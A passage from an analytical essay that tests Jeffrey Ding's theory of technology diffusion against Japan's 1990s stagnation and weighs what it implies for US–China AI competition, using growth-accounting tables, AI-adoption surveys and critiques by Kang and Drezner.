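Y/N = A^(1/(1−θ)) × (K/Y)^(θ/(1−θ)) × h × (E/N).

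The productivity term has an exponent because better technology also leads companies to invest more, and this version of the equation includes the effect of that extra capital in the productivity term. The table shows each term's contribution to yearly growth, in percentage points. The figures do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| | 1983–1991 | 1991–2000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per person aged 20–69 | 3.6 | 0.5 | −3.1 |
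| Productivity | 3.7 | 0.3 | −3.4 |
| Capital relative to output | 0.2 | 1.4 | +1.2 |
| Hours per worker | −0.5 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Workers per person aged 20–69 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.5 |

Slower productivity growth accounts for more than the whole slowdown, because capital growth offset part of its effect. Removing the exponent turns 3.7 and 0.3 into TFP growth of about 2.4 and 0.2 percent a year, the rates Ding cites. Hayashi and Prescott's main result is compatible with Ding's theory because they take the TFP slowdown as given. Slow diffusion and zombie lending are both possible explanations of that slowdown.

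Shorter working hours were a separate cause of Japan's stagnation. A 1988 law set out to cut the standard working week from 44 hours to 40. Hours fell by 0.9 percent a year between 1991 and 2000, which took about 8 percent off output per person over the period. This did not make an hour of work less productive, so it cannot explain the TFP gap. The fall in Japan's GDP per head relative to America's therefore overstates how badly Japanese productivity did.

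### Fewer people of working age

Japan's population aged 15 to 64 shrank by about 14 percent between 1991 and 2019, while America's grew by about 30 percent. Fernández-Villaverde, Ventura and Yao (2023), in *The Wealth of Working Nations*, argue that this explains most of the difference in economic growth between the two countries. They compared yearly growth rates for those years on several measures.

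| Yearly growth, 1991–2019 (percent) | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 0.83 | 2.58 |
| GDP per head | 0.76 | 1.63 |
| GDP per person aged 15–64 | 1.39 | 1.65 |
| GDP per worker | 0.65 | 1.49 |
| GDP per hour worked | 1.26 | 1.53 |

The gap between U.S. and Japanese growth shrinks from 1.75 percentage points to 0.26 when growth is measured in GDP per working-age person. From 1998 to 2019, Japan grew slightly faster on this measure, by a total of 31.9 percent compared with 29.5 percent in the United States.

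This is a strong argument against calling the whole period a failure of Japanese technology or policy, but it does not explain why Japan failed to overtake the United States. Japan started behind in output per hour and then grew more slowly, so it would have stayed behind even with a stable population. Ageing does not explain the lost decade either. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues also built a growth model that allows for the shrinking workforce, and Japan did clearly worse in the 1990s than the model predicted.

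The choice of measure and starting year also makes Japan look better. In 1998, Japan was in a banking crisis and the United States was in a boom. Output per working-age person rises when more of those people take jobs, and employment among them rose much faster in Japan. Between 2011 and 2018, growth in Japan's output per working-age person recovered to a little over half its 1980s rate, but only because people worked more hours. Output per hour grew at about a fifth of its 1980s rate.

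More recent work also suggests that the American advantage from computers was temporary. In *The Causes of Japan's Economic Slowdown* (2021), Fukao, Kim and Kwon compared 2005–2015 with the previous ten years and found that TFP growth slowed more in the United States, France and Britain than in Japan. They attribute Japan's slow growth in the later decade to weak investment and the shrinking workforce. Ding's explanation is therefore most useful for the decade after 1995.

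### Which came first

The timing is a problem for Ding's explanation, because Japan's slump began about four years before the American acceleration. On his figures, Japan had only 5 percent of the TFP gap left to close in 1991. If its TFP had kept growing at 2.4 percent a year, and American TFP had grown at 1 percent, Japan would have caught up before 1995. In that case, Japan failed to overtake the United States because of a slump that started before computers had raised American productivity much.

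Two things weaken this objection. Growth of 2.4 percent was unlikely to last, because it came partly from the boom and partly from copying the leader, which gets harder as the gap closes. The size of the gap is also uncertain. Jorgenson and Nomura put Japanese TFP at only 86 percent of the American level in 1990. From there, the same growth rates would have brought Japan level around 2001, and the American acceleration would have delayed that. Jorgenson and Nomura estimate that Japan had fallen to about 82 percent by 2000 and just under 80 percent by 2004.

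The explanations are therefore largely compatible. The crash best explains why Japan stopped catching up in the early 1990s. Ding's theory best explains why the United States then widened its lead, though zombie lending probably contributed too. Ageing explains most of the difference in total GDP growth but little of the difference in productivity. These findings give leading-sector theory little support unless its defenders can show that Japan would have overtaken the United States without the crash.

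It is harder to tell whether slow computerization caused the weak economy or resulted from it. The simplest way the slump could have slowed computerization is through a general collapse in investment, but Fukao reports in *Explaining Japan's Unproductive Two Decades* that Japan's capital kept rising relative to GDP after 1991. Stagnant output accounts for some of that rise. Still, Japan's investment was slow specifically in computers, software and other intangibles.

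Fukao and colleagues looked for the reason in about 22,000 yearly records from Japanese companies between 1995 and 2007. The largest quarter of companies spent 6.6 percent of their value added on IT, and the smallest quarter spent 5 percent. An extra yen of IT spending went with about 6.7 yen of extra output in the typical small company, compared with 4.8 in the typical large one. Those returns are too high to take literally, probably because well-run companies also spend more on IT. But the difference suggests small companies would have gained from more IT and that something stopped them buying it. This mattered more in Japan because small companies were more common there. In retail, 48 percent of Japanese employees worked for companies with fewer than 100 people, versus 37.5 percent in the United States.

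Their explanations support both sides. IT experts were scarce and preferred large employers, as Ding would expect, and 39 percent of companies in a 2008 survey said the shortage held back their use of IT. But Japanese banks also wanted physical assets as security for loans, so a small company could not borrow against its software. When land prices halved, small companies lost much of what they could borrow against. This could have slowed computerization even if Japan had had plenty of programmers. Hayashi and Prescott would object that small companies had enough money of their own, but their evidence comes from totals, which can hide the companies that were short of cash.

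European countries also kept up with the United States in making IT but fell behind in using it, and most of them had no banking crisis like Japan's in the 1990s. This supports Ding, because it shows that slow adoption did not require a slump. But research on Europe also raises a problem for his emphasis on the supply of engineers. *Americans Do IT Better* (2012), by Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen, found that American-owned businesses in Britain got more out of their computers than other businesses there, including those owned by other foreign multinationals. All could hire from the same British workforce, so the three economists attribute the difference to how American companies manage people.

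## What the Japanese case implies for the United States and China

Ding's book ends with the competition between the United States and China in artificial intelligence (AI). When the bank UBS asked him in 2026 which earlier technological revolution was most instructive about AI, he chose the American contest with Japan over computers. His argument has four premises:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology.
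2. No country will be able to keep AI to itself.
3. The country that spreads AI most widely through its economy will gain most from it.
4. The United States is better placed than China to do this.

If all four are true, China could, like Japan, lead the world in several new industries and still fail to overtake the United States.

In his interview with The New Bazaar, Ding gives three reasons for calling AI a general-purpose technology. It keeps improving, many industries already use it, and machine learning patents are cited by later patents in a wider range of fields than biotechnology patents are. Electric vehicles, by contrast, have only one use, and improving cars will do little for AI even though better AI will change how companies make them.

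Ding compares China's electric vehicles with Japan's consumer electronics. Japan had excellent manufacturers but weak services, and he expects a similar contrast in China. The comparison works less well for batteries, another Chinese strength, because they are also used in phones, drones and power grids.

The claim that nobody can monopolise AI looks sound for software. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen, a Chinese model, for customer service, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Chips are different because American export controls keep the most advanced AI chips from Chinese companies, whereas a Tokyo bank in the 1990s could buy the same processors as a Chicago bank.

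Ding bases his case for an American advantage partly on a count of universities where at least one researcher had published at a leading AI conference in 2020–2021. The United States had 159 and China had 29. He uses this count as a sign of how many places can train ordinary AI engineers. But it measures research, which Ding elsewhere considers a poor guide to adoption, and it does not show how many engineers each university trains.

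### What Ding wants the United States to do

In *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), a paper for the think tank RAND, Ding argues that Washington is preparing for the wrong contest. He expects a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades, while many officials imagine a sprint to build artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-level abilities or better).

Ding wants Congress to fully fund the workforce training in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 and to support community colleges that teach AI skills. He also favours internships that companies and universities pay for jointly, as in Canada, and openness to foreign students and skilled workers. The Japanese case most directly supports his advice on immigration, since foreign workers accounted for most of America's growing advantage in new IT workers in the late 1990s.

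Ding thinks the Trump administration has done more harm than good. Its AI Action Plan identifies slow adoption as a problem, but he compared this to "treating an ankle sprain while the patient is bleeding out" in a *South China Morning Post* interview excerpted in *China vs. USA* (2026). He told UBS that restrictions on international students and cuts in support for higher education could erode the advantage America once had over Japan. Even so, he said, the United States has "a much larger margin to fail" than China.

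Ding would put less effort into stopping technology from leaking to China. Export controls encourage China to build its own advanced chip industry, and a China whose growth stalls might become more aggressive. But AI needs chips both to train and to run, so controls can slow its spread within China, the factor that matters most in his own theory. Whether the controls are worthwhile depends largely on timing. If AI takes more than a decade to change the economy, China may have replaced the missing chips by then.

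### David Kang on population and complacency

Kang objects that Japan had too few people to overtake the United States, and the same reasoning leads him to conclude that China has enough. In his contribution to Drezner and colleagues, he notes that China has about four times the American population, so it needs only a quarter of American output per head to match total American output.

Kang's population figures for the 1990s are 130 million for Japan and 350 million for the United States. The Japanese figure is slightly high, and the American one is far too high. The United States had about 249 million people at the 1990 census and 281 million at the 2000 census, and 350 million is roughly its population today. In his reply, Ding changes Kang's "one-third" to "about half" but attributes the corrected figure to Kang.

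Kang also blames complacency. He argues that Japan kept the same party in power without making the economic reforms it needed, and that even Prime Minister Shinzo Abe changed little. The number of Japanese students in the United States fell from 46,497 in 2000 to 13,959 in 2023, which Kang takes as a sign that the country had turned inward. That decline came after the lost decade, so it could be a result of stagnation, and Japan also had fewer young people to send.

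His figures for China contain another slip. He says its economy grew 9.5 percent a year, from $200 billion in 1990 to $11.5 trillion in 2019. Growth at that rate multiplies an economy by about 14 in 29 years, so the starting figure should be a little over $800 billion. The growth rate is plausible, and the point that China grew far faster than Japan still holds.

Ding replies that power combines economic size with efficiency. He draws on the political scientist Michael Beckley, who multiplies a country's GDP by its GDP per head. In Kang's scenario, China has four times America's population and a quarter of its output per head, so it would match America's total output but have only a quarter of its score on Beckley's measure. To match the American score with that population, China would need half of America's output per head, which would make its total output twice America's.

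This is a good answer about China, but the same formula supports Kang on Japan. With half the American population, Japan would have needed about 41 percent more output per head than the United States to match American power. China does not need to be more productive than the United States to do so, which is a large difference between the two cases, at least for anyone interested in power and not only in productivity.

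Ding adds that China is further behind the United States than Japan was at its peak, with GDP now around 65 percent of the American level, against Japan's 71. Both figures appear to use market exchange rates. After adjusting for lower prices in China, its economy has been larger than the American one for about a decade, while Japan's, adjusted the same way, never got much above 40 percent of the American level. Ding's point is stronger for output per person, where China is at about 16 percent of the American level at market exchange rates and roughly 30 percent after adjusting for prices, compared with Japan's 85 percent.

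Kang also notes that Ding's book attributes 78 percent of China's growth between 1978 and 2007 to total factor productivity, and takes this as a sign that China can keep catching up. Ding leaves this point unanswered. Much of that growth presumably came from adopting methods already in use abroad. Such growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that China is generally bad at spreading technology, though it may be worse at spreading software than factory methods.

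### Daniel Drezner on prediction and politics

Drezner objects that nobody can identify general-purpose technologies in advance. A country that trained AI engineers will have prepared for the wrong revolution if green technologies turn out to have wider uses than AI. Ding replies that researchers can make reasonable early guesses. Sergio Petralia, for example, measures how general a technology is by counting the different classes of patents that use its vocabulary.

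Such tests can't remove the uncertainty. In his book, Ding himself gives the example of nanotechnology, which many people around 2000 expected to be transformative. The objection matters less for AI than it would have ten years ago, because companies in so many industries now use the technology. But it still matters when choosing which skills to teach. Ding told The New Bazaar that a training policy designed a few years earlier might have concentrated on image recognition and missed language models.

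Drezner also objects that the theory leaves out politics. He argues that new technologies create losers who may resist them, and that few politicians will fund policies whose benefits arrive decades later. Ding accepts that the politics need more research. He suggests that decentralised education systems may respond better to new demands, and he cites the CHIPS Act's training programmes as proof that governments can invest for the long term.

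That example helps Drezner more than Ding. Ding himself told The New Bazaar that the Act's money for chip factories was larger and arrived sooner than its money for training, because no concentrated interest group lobbies for slightly better technical education. He also replies that his job was to explain how technology changes the balance of power, and that putting the answer into practice is up to policymakers. This is a fair defence of the theory, but his forecast that America will lead in AI depends on what American politicians do, so he cannot leave politics out of it.

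### Is China still slow to adopt technology?

Ding's early evidence included China's 20th place in 2018 in robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. For a while, he seemed to be wrong based on newer figures. The International Federation of Robotics, which compiles the ranking, put China fifth for 2021, with a density of 322, ahead of the United States (Robohub, *China overtakes USA in robot density, according to World Robotics 2022 Report*).

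That figure was far too high. In *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, Michael counted all of China's manufacturing workers and got a density of 167. In April 2026, the IFR switched to updated Chinese employment data and reported 166 robots for 2024, which put China 22nd. For 2025, Evertiq's Swedish trade report *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026) ranked China 19th with 193 and the United States eighth with 323.

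China's rank is almost the same as when Ding first cited it, but China is catching up quickly. Its density rose by 147 percent between 2020 and 2025. If both countries kept growing at their 2025 rates, China would pass the United States in about five years. China also installed 59 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

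Robots are weak evidence for Ding's argument, since Japan had more than half of the world's industrial robots in the 1980s and still fell behind. Business software is a better test. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (May 2026), Ding wrote that Chinese businesses used cloud computing (computing power and software rented over the internet) at half the American rate. This is a handicap because companies often get AI through the cloud. Ding also told UBS that Chinese companies are less willing to pay for language models and less likely to keep digital records.

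Surveys of AI use give conflicting results. The table combines three surveys collected by CSIS with figures from China Innovation Watch, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

| Share using AI (percent) | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations using generative AI, SAS survey, 2024 | 83 | 65 |
| People using AI for work, McKinsey survey, 2025 (Greater China and North America) | 56 | 57 |
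| Working-age people using AI, Microsoft estimate, November 2025 | 15.4 | 26.3 |
| People using generative AI, separate national surveys, late 2025 | 42.8 | 54.6 |

The two estimates for Chinese individuals in late 2025 differ by a factor of almost three. Microsoft's estimate uses data from its own products, which probably miss many Chinese users. In the last row, the Chinese figure is a share of the whole population, including children and pensioners, while the American figure covers only working-age adults. If nine tenths of China's 602 million users were of working age, about 55 percent of its working-age people would be using generative AI, the same share as in the United States. By August 2026, S&P Global (2026) found that 89 percent of online adults in China were using it.

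Ding distrusts surveys that ask companies whether they use AI, because a company can say it does after very little experimentation. He would rather look at job advertisements and at how much text companies pay to process with AI models. Citi's *AI Transition* (2026) gives his view some support, describing chatbot use in China as broad but shallow.

The Chinese government now shares Ding's emphasis on diffusion. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for AI devices, agents and applications to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment explains in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that such targets are usually too vague to measure. Beijing sets them to show local officials and investors what it wants, so that officials will subsidise it in the hope of promotion and private money will follow. Sheehan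 thinks a similar 2015 plan for the internet had a real effect.

He doubts that this will work as well again. Falling income from land sales has left many local governments short of money, and private investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. AI is also harder to introduce in factories than mobile payments were in restaurants. But rich cities such as Shanghai and Shenzhen can still pay for trials, and companies elsewhere can copy what succeeds.

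The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) argues that China may already be years ahead in putting AI to work, citing its use in factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. Those examples don't show how widely ordinary companies use AI. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, argue that weak demand, overcapacity and falling prices will hold China back. If they are right, Ding's theory may be harder to test in China, as it is in Japan, because a slump could again slow both growth and the adoption of technology.

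Ding's judgement still holds for cloud computing and, for now, for robots per worker. For AI, the evidence is too mixed to support his confidence. He told UBS it would be "very surprising" for China to become the leader in diffusion, but personal use of AI already looks roughly equal in the two countries. The surveys of organizations and workers also do not show a clear American lead.

### How AI may differ from computers

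AI is spreading faster than computers did. The number of generative AI users in China rose from 249 million to 602 million during 2025, according to China Innovation Watch. People can reach AI through phones and computers they already own, so companies don't have to buy new machines first. But this removes only part of the delay that Ding describes, because a bank that gives its staff a chatbot still has to decide which jobs to change and who checks the results.

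AI can also write software, which could weaken the analogy with Japan, where small companies struggled to find programmers. A retailer in a poor Chinese province might now get a stock-control program by describing what it needs. When The New Bazaar raised this possibility in December 2024, Ding conceded that adopting AI might require creativity, communication and knowledge of the humanities as well as engineering. He still thought engineering mattered, because it turns new methods into standard procedures that people with less expertise can follow.

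An experiment at OpenAI offers some evidence for both views. Ding describes how three engineers built a software product without writing any of its code by hand. Instead, they set goals for AI agents and checked the agents' work, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor code. Engineers were still necessary, but each program may need far fewer of them. If so, a country's number of engineers will matter less than it did in the 1990s. Good management may matter more, as it seems to have done for American-owned businesses in Britain.

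The most serious challenge to the analogy is that AI may speed up research on AI itself. In 2024 Ding called this a reasonable argument and said neither side was definitively right. He still expected diffusion to take decades, because people would have to supervise the new systems and reorganize their work around them.

By May 2026 Ding was more dismissive. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had claimed in a paper on how the contest with China might look in 2028 that a military could put new AI capabilities into use within weeks. Ding replied that more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies had taken far longer to spread, and that electricity had taken decades to change armed forces. He allowed that AI "could be different" if it improved itself, but pointed to the OpenAI experiment as a sign of how much reorganization would still be necessary. A reader objected that he had not taken seriously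 the chance of massive improvement in a short time.

The slow adoption of electricity is good evidence of how long people take to reorganize a factory, but electric motors could not help plan the new layout. AI can already do some of the work of reorganizing, including writing software, drafting procedures and training staff. The better it gets at this, the less useful past delays are for predicting how long the next one will last. Changing laws, earning customers' trust and constructing new buildings would still take time, so faster progress in AI would shorten the long process Ding describes without necessarily making it quick.
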